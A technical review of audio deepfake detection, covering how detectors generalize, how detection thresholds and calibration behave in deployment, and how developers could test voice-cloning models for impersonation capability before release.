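A change of language alone reduces detectors' accuracy surprisingly little. Ciobanu and colleagues trained six detectors on Arabic, German, Romanian, Russian and Spanish and tested them on English and Mandarin. When the genuine speech came from the same source as in training and the fakes came from the same family of tools, four of the detectors had equal error rates below 0.3%. When the sources and generators also changed, the lowest equal error rate was 11.8%.

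*Where are we in audio deepfake detection?* (2024) similarly suggests that the realism of the fakes matters more than the language. In its tests, large pre-trained speech models still detected fakes well in other languages after further training on English alone.

The results on ML-ITW fit this view. Detectors performed poorly even in English, where three representative ones had equal error rates of 34%, 45% and 46%. Which languages were hard also varied by detector. For French, AASIST had an error rate of 16% and ML_SSLFG 80%. If French were hard in itself, both should have performed poorly. But some languages have few clips, so the figures for those languages are unreliable.

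Language still has some effect on accuracy. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, the retrained detectors were about 7% less accurate on other languages than on English, and *AUDDT* reports a severe loss of accuracy on unseen languages. But internet recordings in different languages usually also differ in platform, microphone and generator, so such comparisons tend to overstate the effect of language.

### The speaker's identity as a shortcut

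A detector might also learn which voices tend to be genuine rather than what synthetic speech sounds like. This is plausible because the training set of the 2019 challenge has only 20 speakers. Dar and Ross looked for evidence of it with a measure they call the identity sensitivity score.

The score measures how much a detector's adjusted estimate varies with the choice of reference speaker. The calculation converts the detector's estimated probability that a clip is fake, p, into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). It then adds five times the speaker similarity between the clip and a reference speaker, and converts the sum back into a probability. Repeating this with ten reference speakers gives ten probabilities, and the score is the spread of the middle half of them. Among clips that the detector AASIST classified wrongly, the median score was 29 times as high as among those it classified correctly.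 For the detector RawNet2, it was 52 times as high.

Much of this difference may be unrelated to voices. The calculation never changes the recording or reruns the detector, and it moves a probability near 0.5 more than one near 0 or 1. Suppose the similarities to two reference speakers are 0 and 0.2, which add 0 and 1 to the log-odds. A clip with p = 0.50 then gets probabilities of 0.50 and 0.73, which differ by 0.23. A clip with p = 0.01 gets 0.01 and 0.027, which differ by less than 0.02. Detectors make many of their errors on clips with probabilities near 0.5, so those errors would have high scores even if the detector did not use the speaker's identity.

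Dar and Ross recognized this connection and tried a more direct test. For each detector, they took 500 genuine clips that it had classified correctly, half with the highest sensitivity scores and half with the lowest, and used voice conversion to give each clip another person's voice. AASIST's output changed 19 times as much for the high-scoring clips as for the low-scoring ones, and RawNet2's changed 31 times as much. But a converted clip is synthetic, so a good detector's output should change. The high-scoring clips also started closer to the threshold. Converting each clip back into its own speaker's voice would help separate the effect of a new identity from that of the conversion.

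XMAD-Bench suggests that this shortcut is not the main cause. Each genuine clip has a fake counterpart in the same person's voice, so recognizing the speaker doesn't help a detector tell them apart. The detectors made almost no errors on new speakers when the generators and sources were familiar, but they lost accuracy when those changed.

### Narrow training data

All these changes reduce accuracy more when a detector has learned from a narrow range of recordings. Adding more recordings of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Müller and colleagues took the detector that had performed best on In-the-Wild and retrained it on all of ASVspoof 2019, including the part usually reserved for testing. Its equal error rate on In-the-Wild was 33.1%, almost unchanged. The extra clips added new speakers and generators but came from the same studio recordings.

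Li and colleagues tested the effect of training data more directly. They kept the detector design (AASIST with XLS-R) and the training settings fixed, and changed only the training collection. Five of the eight collections gave these equal error rates:

| Training collection | ASVspoof 2019 | In-the-Wild | ML-ITW |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 0.15% | 7.3% | 49.4% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 16.9% | 14.4% | 42.9% |
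| Codecfake | 2.0% | 5.1% | 35.9% |
| SpeechFake | 10.6% | 2.6% | 32.9% |
| SpoofCeleb | 20.8% | 3.6% | 27.7% |

The training collection that gave the best result on the 2019 challenge gave the worst on ML-ITW. Training on SpoofCeleb, which has more varied speakers, cut the error on ML-ITW by nearly half, to 27.7%, which is still far too high for most uses. Training on real internet recordings can also fail if they come from a narrow source. Detectors trained on FSW, a collection from four Chinese platforms, had an error of 36.8% on ML-ITW and 48.0% on the English speech of In-the-Wild, which is close to guessing.

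Gajewska and colleagues found that adding noise, compression and other distortions to the training clips helped only modestly with the fraud recordings, while adding fakes from real incidents helped a lot. Hong and colleagues got large gains from distorted training clips, but their test clips differed from the training clips mainly in the added distortion. The fraud recordings probably differed in their generators and style of speech as well, which may explain the smaller gains. Chandra and colleagues also saw large gains from real-world examples. Training AASIST on 60% of their collection raised its AUC on the rest from 0.43 to 0.91.

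Even so, a detector's training collection alone is a poor guide to how it will perform. Wang and colleagues also trained a detector that used a pre-trained speech model on ASVspoof 5, and its error rate on In-the-Wild was 2.5%, compared with 14.4% for Li and colleagues' detector. The two groups used different classifiers and training settings. In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025), adding ASVspoof 5 to other training data improved results on some tests but worsened them on In-the-Wild and, unexpectedly, on ASVspoof 5 itself. The researchers got their best results by leaving out the ASVspoof 5 clips and having the detector learn from another model trained on them.

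*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won’t Generalize* (2025) argues that developers can't solve the problem by adding a few more collections of recordings. According to the paper, the differences between real and synthetic speech vary with the recording conditions, so few of them help a detector in all conditions. The range of conditions is also unlimited and keeps changing.

That argument depends on how much the traces of synthesis have in common, and the evidence is mixed. With training clips from the same challenge, pre-trained speech models reduced the error on In-the-Wild from about 34% to 7%, so some of what a detector learns transfers. On ML-ITW, the same kind of detector was no better than guessing. Even if no detector can cover every condition, a bank that receives only telephone calls needs one that works on its own calls and that it can update as generators change.

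### High scores and the interests behind them

Some recent results look much better. Besides the 2.5% from Wang and colleagues, training on SpeechFake brought the error on In-the-Wild to 2.6%. These are real improvements on the 34% of 2022, but they don't mean that detectors can now handle internet recordings in general. Wang and colleagues ran their detector, trained only on ASVspoof 5, on 14 test sets, including these:

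| Test set | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| DFADD | 1.5% |
| LibriSeVoc | 2.0% |
| In-the-Wild | 2.5% |
| ASVspoof 5 | 10.6% |
| FakeOrReal | 12.6% |
| Codecfake | 21.7% |
| ADD 2022, first track | 24.1% |
| Sonar | 25.6% |

The average over all 14 sets was 11.7%. In-the-Wild was one of the easiest sets for this detector, even easier than the evaluation clips from the challenge that supplied its training data. The four leading challenge entries did worse on In-the-Wild than on those clips. In-the-Wild has been public since 2022, so developers may have chosen designs partly because they do well on it.

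Schäfer and Steinebach (2026), in *Reality Check*, report a similar contrast between two collections of internet recordings. With the threshold at the point of equal error, the F1 score was 91% on In-the-Wild but only 53% on SocialDF, a collection from social media. The F1 score combines the share of fakes that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

Tests on many datasets give a better estimate of a detector's accuracy. Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Speech DF Arena*, set up a public ranking based on 14 datasets and found high error rates on unfamiliar kinds of recording. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) describes a detector that has since beaten the other public systems in that ranking by a wide margin. Its developers credit varied training data, balanced sampling from different sources and a wide range of distortions, rather than a complex design. This is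 the best evidence that broader data can help a lot, though developers can tune detectors to the ranking because its 14 datasets are known.

Commercial detectors have reached still higher scores on clones from current products. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*, from a company that evaluates voice AI for its developers, compared 16 detectors in mid-2026. The test had 4,524 English clips in six file formats, half of them genuine and half commercial voice clones. Four commercial detectors classified more than 95% correctly:

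| Detector | Correct | Genuine clips rejected | Fake clips accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemble AI | 98.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Whispeak | 97.7% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
| Aurigin AI | 96.8% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Pindrop | 95.1% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | 83.5% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | 71.3% | 53.7% | 3.6% |

The nine open-source detectors, including those trained on ASVspoof 5, classified between 48% and 63% of the clips correctly. Podonos concludes that they don't generalize, but some may only have had a badly placed threshold. One rejected every clip, which would give 50% on this test however well its scores separated real clips from fake ones. In later rounds, an open-source model passed 95%. By the time the ranking had grown to 28 systems, 13 had passed 95%, and the leader had reached 99.93%.

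Podonos keeps the test's correct labels secret, and entrants submit a decision for each clip, so they have to choose their thresholds without knowing the answers. But the clips are public, and companies can enter by running their own detectors and emailing the results, so they could study the clips first. The high scores also apply only to English and to the generators Podonos chose.

Both the tester and the companies have a commercial interest in the results. Podonos makes its money from the voice AI industry. Resemble AI, which ranked first of 16, sells both voice cloning and detection, and has used Podonos to evaluate one of its own voice-cloning models. After an earlier round that tested eight systems, Resemble AI's chief executive publicized the results on the company's website (Ahmed (2026), in *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark Results*). None of this shows that the scores are wrong,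 and the test is more informative than the figures of around 99% that, according to Podonos, vendors routinely report from their own test sets.

Chandra and colleagues also tested detectors from Pindrop, Hive and Reality Defender, among other companies, on Deepfake-Eval-2024, where the best commercial result for audio was 89%. They used versions from December 2024, so part of the difference between the two tests' results may reflect later progress. The researchers' contracts required them to keep each company's results anonymous, so a buyer can't compare how the same company did on both tests.

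## Setting a detection threshold when the answers are not known

The equal error rate overstates how well a detector performs in use, because it is calculated at a threshold that a tester can find only on clips with known labels. A bank doesn't know which of its calls are fake, so it has to set a threshold beforehand, usually on someone else's labelled clips.

### A threshold moved to new recordings

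Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a published detector, AASIST with XLS-R, which its developers had trained on ASVspoof 2019. On test clips from that challenge, its EER was 0.21%, at a threshold score of 4.97. They then ran the unchanged detector at the same threshold on In-the-Wild and on part of the ASVspoof 2021 deepfake collection.

| Test clips | EER | Genuine clips rejected at 4.97 | Fakes accepted at 4.97 | Average of the two errors |
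|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-the-Wild | 11.2% | 78.7% | 0.3% | 39.5% |
| ASVspoof 2021, deepfakes | 7.9% | 33.9% | 0.2% | 17.1% |

The last column is the half total error rate, which would be 50% for a detector that accepted or rejected everything. On In-the-Wild, genuine clips tended to score higher than fakes, so the EER was only 11.2%, but most genuine clips scored below the threshold of 4.97. A much lower threshold would have worked far better, but finding it requires the labels.

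A bank that rejected 79% of its genuine callers would soon notice and lower the threshold. A threshold that lets fakes through is harder to notice. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, set thresholds for 11 detectors at the point of equal error on six pooled public collections, then ran the detectors on synthetic speech in 66 languages. One detector, Nes2Net, rejected 99.8% of the Chechen fakes, 5.8% of the English ones and 0.01% of the Catalan ones. The languages had different mixes of generators, so language may not be the only cause.

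A high rejection rate in that experiment may come from a detector that also rejects a lot of genuine speech. The detector AASIST3 rejected 93% of the English fakes, but at the same threshold it had rejected about 41% of the genuine clips in the pooled collections. The new collection contains no genuine speech, so it can't be used to measure how many real speakers the detector would have rejected.

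The right threshold also depends on the training data and the attack. In *A General Model for Deepfake Speech Detection* (2026), the equal-error threshold was −1.38 after training on one dataset and 1.45 after training on another. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026) reports false positive rates above 70% when the attack differed from the one used to set the threshold, and recommends resetting it whenever the attack changes.

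Even a change in the speaker's emotion can make a detector miss more fakes at a fixed threshold. Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, set thresholds for seven detectors on speech with one steady emotion, then tested them on speech in which the emotion changed partway through. For fakes modelled on emotional monologues from online videos, the detectors' miss rates rose by 10 to 25 percentage points. In a more controlled test with the same speakers and sentences, one detector's miss rate rose by 6.8 points, but its EER rose by only 1.1 points, an increase that could be due to chance. The EER alone would not have revealed the problem.

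### Why rescaling can't change the equal error rate

Zhou and Wang prove that rescaling a detector's scores cannot change the EER if the scores stay in the same order. This includes rescaling to correct scores that are too low on new recordings.

Suppose two genuine clips score 6 and 3, and two fakes score 4 and 1. Subtracting 4 from each score and halving the result gives 1 and −0.5 for the genuine clips, and 0 and −1.5 for the fakes. A threshold of 3.5 on the old scores accepts one genuine clip and one fake, and a threshold of −0.25 on the new scores accepts the same two clips.

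The general proof works the same way. Let g be any function that gives a higher output for a higher input. A score s is above a threshold t exactly when g(s) is above g(t), so every threshold on the old scores accepts the same clips as some threshold on the new scores, and vice versa. You can therefore get the same error rates with either set of scores, including the point where the two errors are equal.

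Rescaling does change which clips a fixed threshold rejects. In the example, a user who kept the threshold at 3.5 after rescaling would reject all four clips. Rescaling can therefore make a detector much more useful, or useless, without changing the EER. If a developer reports that such a rescaling improved the EER, Zhou and Wang suspect that the code has an error or that the method had access to the labels.

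The AUC has the same limitation, because it too depends only on the order of the scores, as *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) points out.

### A correction that depends on the share of fakes

Zhou and Wang tried seven corrections that use the new recordings but not their labels. The most successful correction on In-the-Wild treats the highest-scoring quarter of the clips as genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter as fake. It then fits a scale and an offset that separate the two groups, and places the threshold at zero. This cut the average error from 39.5% to 24.4%. The detector still rejected 47.3% of genuine clips, and the EER stayed at 11.2%, as the proof implies.

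On the 2021 deepfakes, the same correction made the detector accept every clip as genuine, for an average error of 50%, probably because so few of the clips were genuine. About 63% of In-the-Wild is genuine, so the highest-scoring quarter can be mostly genuine and the lowest-scoring quarter mostly fake. In the 2021 sample, only 1,149 of 30,592 clips are genuine. The highest-scoring quarter has 7,648 clips, so at least 85% of the clips that the method treated as genuine were fakes, and it was mostly separating high-scoring fakes from low-scoring ones. When Zhou and Wang ran the fitting procedure to completion, the average error was 17.4%, still no better than the 17.1% without any correction.

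A bank would have the opposite problem. If one call in a thousand is spoofed, almost all the calls in the lowest-scoring quarter come from genuine customers, and the correction would probably set the threshold among those calls' scores.

None of the other corrections was reliable either. One reduced the average error on the 2021 clips from 17.1% to 15.5% but raised it on In-the-Wild from 39.5% to 43.7%. The study covers only one detector. A method that first estimates the share of fakes might do better. Zhou and Wang recommend that researchers test any such correction with at least two shares of fakes and report both error rates at a threshold carried over from the training data.

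A bank can set a threshold without labels by flagging the lowest-scoring 1% of all its calls. Because nearly all the calls are genuine, this keeps the false rejection rate at about 1%. But the bank won't know what share of the fakes it catches.

### Scores that measure evidence

Choosing a threshold would be easier if a given score always meant the same thing. Calibration is the degree to which a detector's scores can be read as evidence of known strength. *WeDefense* (Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues, 2026) loosely describes poorly calibrated scores as systematically too high or too low.

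The standard form for a calibrated score is the log-likelihood ratio:

LLR = ln(probability of the evidence if the clip is genuine / probability of the evidence if it is spoofed)

An LLR of 0 favours neither answer. An LLR of 2.3 means that the evidence is about ten times as probable if the clip is genuine as if it is fake, because ln 10 is about 2.3. An LLR of −2.3 means that the evidence is about ten times as probable if the clip is fake.

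With calibrated scores, users of the same detector can each calculate a threshold from their own circumstances. In the ASVspoof 5 cost formula, β is the weight of false rejections relative to false acceptances. Accepting a clip has the lower expected cost when its LLR is above −ln β. For the challenge's β of 1.90, the threshold is −0.64. For the bank with a β of about 75, it is −4.3, so the bank should reject a call only if the evidence is at least 75 times as probable for a fake call as for a genuine one.

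Two entries in the open condition of ASVspoof 5 show what happens without calibration. T45 won, and T27 came third. Wang and colleagues calculated each entry's cost at the best threshold and at the preset threshold of −0.64:

| Entry | EER | Cost at the best threshold | Cost at the preset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| T45 | 2.6% | 0.075 | 1.000 |
| T27 | 3.4% | 0.094 | 0.138 |

T45 separated real clips from fake ones better than any other entry, but it accepted every clip at the preset threshold of −0.64 because its scores all lay between 0 and 1. Fifteen of the 34 entries had a cost of 1 or more at that threshold, which is no better than accepting every clip.

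T45 probably gave its scores as probabilities. Wang and colleagues converted each score y into log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), which turns 0.9 into 2.2, 0.5 into 0 and 0.1 into −2.2. After the conversion, the preset threshold corresponded to an original score of about 0.34, and T45's decisions were much better. Its EER stayed the same because the conversion doesn't change the order of the scores.

T27's developers had calibrated their scores from the start with logistic regression, which uses labelled clips to find the multiplier and offset that turn raw scores into approximate LLRs.

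A measure called Cllr tests calibration and separation together. A genuine clip with score s gets a penalty of log₂(1 + e^(−s)), and a spoofed clip gets log₂(1 + e^s). Cllr is the mean of the two groups' average penalties. For a genuine clip, a score of 3 gives a penalty of 0.07 and a score of −3 gives 4.4, so confident mistakes raise Cllr sharply. A detector that gives every clip a score of 0 has a Cllr of 1. T27 had a Cllr of 0.19, and T45 had 0.79.

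Calibration can also fail on new recordings. Zhang and colleagues calibrated a detector on development clips, which lowered its detection cost at a preset threshold from 0.417 to 0.224 on separate evaluation clips. But its Cllr was still 0.564 on those clips, compared with 0.076 on the development clips. Zhou and Wang's detector already produced log-odds scores, but its threshold still failed on In-the-Wild. Converting T45's scores corrected a mismatch of scale, which is easy to do. If genuine speech from a new source gets different scores, the operator needs labelled recordings from that source.

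### When fakes are rare, most alarms are false

In the earlier telephone example, one call in a thousand is spoofed, and the detector misses 5% of spoofed calls and flags 5% of genuine ones. In a million calls, it would raise 50,900 alarms, of which 950, or about 1.9%, would be right.

A stricter limit on false rejections helps. For *On Deepfake Voice Detection*, Microsoft researchers had 80 people act out legitimate and fraudulent calls to a call centre, using cloning tools of their choice for the fraudulent ones. At a threshold that rejected 1% of genuine speech, the researchers' preferred detector caught 88.2% of the fakes fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those played through a loudspeaker. The table applies these rates, and those from Zhou and Wang's test on In-the-Wild, to the same million calls:

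| Error rates taken from | Fakes caught | Genuine calls flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 5% example | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Microsoft, fed into the phone | 882 | 9,990 | 8.1% |
| Microsoft, loudspeaker | 763 | 9,990 | 7.1% |
| Zhou and Wang, threshold carried over | 997 | 786,213 | 0.13% |

If the detector caught 88.2% of the 1,000 fakes and half of its alarms had to be right, it could flag only 882 genuine calls, a false rejection rate of about 0.09%.

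The EER is a poor guide to how a detector performs at such strict limits. The Microsoft detector had similar EERs on the ASVspoof 2021 deepfakes (3.3%) and on most of ASVspoof 5 (3.8%). With false rejections limited to 1%, however, it missed 6.7% of the fakes in the first collection and 33.8% in the second. In another comparison, extra training data lowered the EER on ASVspoof 5 from 8.2% to 5.5% but slightly raised the share of missed fakes, from 46.7% to 48.4%.

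Even in the 5% example, a flagged call is about 19 times as likely to be spoofed as the average call. Alarms are more reliable where fakes are common. If half the clips that people send to a fact-checker are fake, the same detector's alarms are right 95% of the time.

### What a developer can expect from outside detectors

A low EER on a voice-cloning model's output is weak support for a developer's argument that release is safe because banks and platforms can detect that output. The banks and platforms choose their own thresholds, and they may have set them before the model existed. If the model's clones score higher than older fakes, more of them will pass until someone notices.

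Operators also have good reason to keep their thresholds lenient, even if that means missing more clones. King (2026), in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection*, writes that every detector will label some genuine speech as fake.

A more informative test would run the model's output through detectors at the thresholds operators use, over the channels where fraud happens, and report both error rates. Even a good result would apply only to those operators, and many victims, like the mother in Martinez, answer an ordinary phone with no detector on the line.

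*Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* argues that high-stakes decisions shouldn't depend on detection alone, and that detectors should support other safeguards, such as records of where a recording came from. A developer who relies on others to detect voice clones should therefore still restrict who can make them, and treat detection as a way to reduce the harm from clones that get out.

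## How to measure impersonation capability before release

Developers publish little about how well their models can impersonate people. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the models introduced in July 2026 for spoken conversation in ChatGPT. Red teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, tested whether GPT-Live would impersonate people. OpenAI reports that voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default" and that it concentrated on other problems, such as sexual content and emotional reliance. It doesn't report how many attempts the red teamers made or how many succeeded, though it publishes scores for other kinds of disallowed content, six in tests with real users' recordings and eight in tests with synthetic ones.

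The red teamers worked without system-level safeguards, such as the automatic checks that can interrupt a conversation, and they first tested models with no safety training. Their finding is therefore evidence about the models rather than the safeguards. But it could mean either that the models couldn't copy a voice or that they could and rarely did, in which case a user might still find a way to make them do it. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that ChatGPT uses a set of predefined voices, with safeguards against imitating a real person. For its earlier GPT-4o voice mode, OpenAI published accuracy figures for the classifier that blocked unapproved voices, but those figures measure a safeguard and not what the model can do.

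### Impersonation in safety frameworks

OpenAI also reviewed GPT-Live under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. The framework tracks three categories: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The reviewers concluded that GPT-Live, without help from other models, couldn't plausibly reach the "High" level in any of them. Impersonation isn't one of the categories, so a model could copy voices perfectly without reaching a threshold.

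Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has misuse thresholds for three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Manipulation is the closest to impersonation, but its threshold covers models that substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour during interactions with them. A model that only supplies a fraudster with a voice might never reach it. Google has other safety practices for less severe risks, but Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) describes them only in general terms and gives no figure for impersonation. To apply the framework, the company tested two of its most generally capable models and judged that the audio models added no relevant capability. This shortcut is reasonable for weapons or cyberattacks, but general capability is a poor guide to whether a model can copy a voice.

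The gap probably exists because developers wrote these frameworks with catastrophes in mind. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve of them, describes their thresholds as points at which specific capabilities would pose severe risk. Voice fraud mostly does its damage in many separate cases, few of which would count as severe on that scale. None of the twelve policies comes from a Chinese developer, though several of the strongest open cloning models do.

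Companies that sell voice cloning measure how closely a clone resembles the speaker, but they publish the results as evidence of quality. The Chinese company MiniMax, for example, published its similarity scores this way. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) calls the model's speech "indistinguishable" from recordings of the same voice in similarity tests but gives no score. Across 11 languages, 45.5% of listeners preferred the generated speech, 44% preferred human recordings and the rest had no preference. For a later version, Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2.1*, 50.3% of ratings in a test with 4,000 listeners put the model's speech level with or above human recordings in human-likeness. Neither listening test measures how often people would mistake a clone for a particular person. Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) requires customers to apply for access to cloning and to upload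 the speaker's recorded consent, but it contains no impersonation test or threshold.

Other developers mention tests without giving results. In a 2025 report on its Nova Sonic voice model, Amazon lists "voice drift and imitation" among the risks that its red teamers examined. According to ElevenLabs' *Safety*, the company red-teams its models before release and blocks the cloning of celebrities' voices. Sony AI's *Not My Voice* had already argued that speech generators need capability evaluations like those that developers increasingly run on language models.

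### Designing a full evaluation

No developer appears to have published a complete protocol for testing impersonation before release. The design below combines methods from several groups and adds the steps that none of them covers.

The closest existing template is *RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 open-weight cloning models on recordings of 204 speakers. It varied the speakers' accents, ages and languages, the reference recordings and the scripts, and measured how well detectors could separate the clones from genuine speech. However, its listening tests covered naturalness and emotion, not identity, and it tested models rather than products with consent checks.

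A developer would start by recruiting people who agree to have their voices cloned. The group should vary in accent, age and language, with several people in each category. In Jin and colleagues' accent test, four of the twelve accents had only one speaker each, so they warn against generalizing about those accents. Tang and Groh used a better-balanced design, with five speakers for each of 20 combinations of accent group, gender and age bracket. They compared each speaker with the other four in the same combination, which is harder for listeners than a comparison with a random stranger. But all their speakers were public figures who spoke American English. Private volunteers are more representative of the relatives and managers whom fraudsters imitate, and their voices are less likely to be in the model's training data.

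Each volunteer would record speech on at least two days, with different equipment each day. The testers would give the model a recording from one day and compare its clones with a recording from another, so that copying the sound of the room doesn't make a clone a closer match. The volunteers should also bring friends or relatives to judge the clones, because testing on strangers can't show whether a clone would convince someone who knows the voice.

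The testers then cut each reference recording to several lengths, such as 3, 10 and 30 seconds and a few minutes. Jin and colleagues found that most of the improvement from longer references came before about 8 to 12 seconds, so a test that used only long references could miss a model's main advantage, which is that it can work from very little speech. The references should also include noisy and telephone-quality recordings. About half of the models in *RVCBench* got the words right nearly as often with a noisy reference as with a clean one, while the others got worse by varying amounts.

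The scripts matter too. Jin and colleagues used texts from real robocalls as well as neutral sentences. An AI judge rated the emotion in the cloned speech as a worse fit for the text when the script came from a robocall, even though the emotions in those scripts were more obvious. If human listeners agree, a test that uses only neutral sentences would overstate how convincing a clone is when it has to sound frightened.

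For the first round, the developer removes every safeguard, including trained refusals, blocked voices, consent checks and output filters. Otherwise a refusal could hide an ability that a user might later bring out. The testers also have to try hard, because, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's capabilities than a developer puts into assessing them. An impersonator can make ten clones and use the best, so the testers should report results for both the average clone and the best of several. If a model converts live speech, they also need to test it in live conversation. If a conversational model has no upload button, they can play it a voice and ask it to continue in that voice.

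### What to measure, and what each measure misses

| Measure | What the testers record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker similarity | Scores from several encoders, against a different real recording | Much of the rhythm, emotion and emphasis |
| Acceptance by verification systems | Share of clones accepted at a threshold fixed in advance | Whether a person would believe the voice |
| Identity matches by listeners | Share of clones that people judge to be the same speaker | The pressure of a real call, and what the caller knows |
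| Detectability | Share of clones missed and of genuine speech rejected, at thresholds fixed in advance | Calls that no detector checks, and clones altered to evade detection |

Sun and colleagues call human listening tests the gold standard and recommend combining them with several automatic measures, which are cheaper to run on thousands of clips. Automatic scores can't simply replace listeners. Tang and Groh used real recordings to model how similarity scores relate to listeners' answers, then applied that model to synthetic voices. For all eleven speech models they tried, synthetic voices with high scores got fewer "same person" answers than predicted. A developer who used this method would therefore overestimate how many people the clones would fool. The size of the error may differ for other cloning systems, since nearly all the synthetic voices came from one commercial product and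 most were mixtures of two speakers.

For verification, testers have to fix the threshold before they count how many clones pass, as Hong and colleagues did, because they could produce almost any acceptance rate by choosing it afterwards. They should use several verification systems, since a clone that passes one may fail another, and ideally ask a few banks to run the clips through their own.

A listening test needs comparison pairs to make its results meaningful. Some should contain two real recordings of one person, and others real recordings of two people with similar voices. Suppose listeners accept 60% of clones. The model is very good if they accept only 70% of the genuine pairs, but much less good if they accept all of them.

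The number of listeners needed per clip depends on the purpose. Ten judgments per clone are enough to estimate a model's average if there are many speakers, but not to identify which clones are dangerous. Tang and Groh had about 10 judgments for each clone, and the split-half reliability (the correlation expected if the test were repeated with different listeners) was 0.58. By the standard formula for longer tests, four times as many judgments would raise it to about 0.85. Testers should also limit how many answers each person gives, since the 10 most active of Tang and Groh's 1,290 listeners supplied 30% of all judgments.

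Detectability varies widely between models. Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on each model's output and took the median equal error rate, which ranged from 0.67% for OZSpeech to 41.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS. Half of the detectors were little better than guessing on Qwen3-TTS, but the middle half of the results ranged from 28.7% to 46.0%, so a developer who tested with one favourable detector could mislead readers. A release test should also report the rates of missed fakes and false alarms at thresholds that operators use, since the equal error rate can hide failures.

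Seo, Aulov and colleagues (2026), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, studied a related problem by testing software meant to disguise a speaker's voice. Besides the equal error rate and a measure of similarity, they recorded how often the true speaker appeared among the 50 closest matches, which was 45% of the time with the weakest software. The same ranking would suit voice cloning because it shows whether a clone is closer to its target than to hundreds of other people, and it doesn't depend on one verification threshold.

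### Repeating the test with the safeguards on

In the second round, the testers use ordinary accounts and try to obtain a usable clone of someone who hasn't agreed to it. They can upload a stranger's recording, submit a false consent statement or ask a conversational model to imitate a voice it has just heard. Long conversations need a separate test, because a model's voice can change without anyone asking. Google DeepMind warns that its live translation model's voice may shift after long pauses, and that the model may get stuck on one voice when several people speak in quick succession.

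The most important result is the share of attempts that produce a convincing clone. If the safeguards let 5% of attempts through and verification systems accept 60% of the resulting clones, about 3% of attempts succeed. Attackers can try again, so testers should also count how many people they could imitate within a fixed amount of time or money.

Developers should also measure how often their safeguards block people from cloning their own voices. ElevenLabs acknowledges that its safeguards sometimes stop legitimate users. A developer could make any safeguard look perfect by rejecting everyone, but this would harm legitimate users, including people who are losing the ability to speak.

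### Absolute capability or added risk

A developer then has to choose what to compare the results with. It can set an absolute limit, such as requiring that a verification system accept no more than 10% of clones. Or it can measure added risk, which is how much more easily people could impersonate others with the new model than with tools that anyone can already download.

The case for measuring added risk starts with what a fraudster would do without the model. The freely available cloning systems that Hong and colleagues tested often got past strict speaker verification, and training them took less than two hours on one consumer graphics card. If a new model does no better, withholding it barely hinders fraudsters but deprives authors, game studios and people with speech impairments of a useful product. An absolute limit that free tools passed years ago would also fail to distinguish minor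 improvements from major ones. Google DeepMind makes the general argument that releasing one more model probably adds little risk if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

Supporters of an absolute limit can reply that small increases add up. Suppose each new open model raises the acceptance rate by 4 percentage points over the best free tool available at the time. Each developer can truthfully say that its own release changed little, but after ten releases the rate has risen by 40 points. The comparison also lets every developer use one careless competitor's unrestricted release to justify its own. And a free tool isn't always a real substitute, because a fraudster who can't set up a model on a graphics card may still be able to use a paid website that needs only five seconds of speech.

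The dispute is therefore largely about whether the people who would misuse the new model could and would use the alternative. Acceptance rates alone can't settle this, so the testers would have to give both tools to people with ordinary computer skills and compare how long they take, how much they spend and how good the results are, including in languages that free tools handle badly.

Google DeepMind defines its misuse thresholds by comparison with a world without generative AI, and considers other public models only when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The same order would work for voice models. The first comparison would show whether a model needs safeguards, and the risk it adds beyond other public models would help determine how strict they should be. The baseline for the first comparison could be a skilled human mimic or an edit of old recordings.

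### How many tests are enough

A small test can easily fail to detect a real difference. Suppose a developer clones 100 people's voices with a new model, and a verification system accepts 62 of the clones. It accepts 58 of another 100 clones from an open model. The difference is 4 percentage points, and its 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) ≈ 0.136, or about 14 points

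The results are therefore compatible with the new model being anywhere from 10 points worse to 18 points better. To reduce the margin of error to 4 points, the developer would need about 1,150 voices for each model.

Cloning the same people with both models is much more efficient. Suppose the verification system accepts both clones for 55 of 100 people, only the new model's clone for 7, only the open model's for 3 and neither for 35. The totals are again 62 and 58, but the differences between easy and difficult voices cancel out. The margin of error falls to about 6 points, which is still larger than the 4-point difference, so the true difference could be zero.

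Under the added-risk yardstick, "we found no significant difference" can be mistaken for "the model adds no risk", and a developer could get that result just by running a small test. The developer should instead decide beforehand how large an increase would be acceptable, say 5 points, and show that the upper end of the range is below it. The upper end is 18 points in the first example and about 10 in the second, so neither test would pass.

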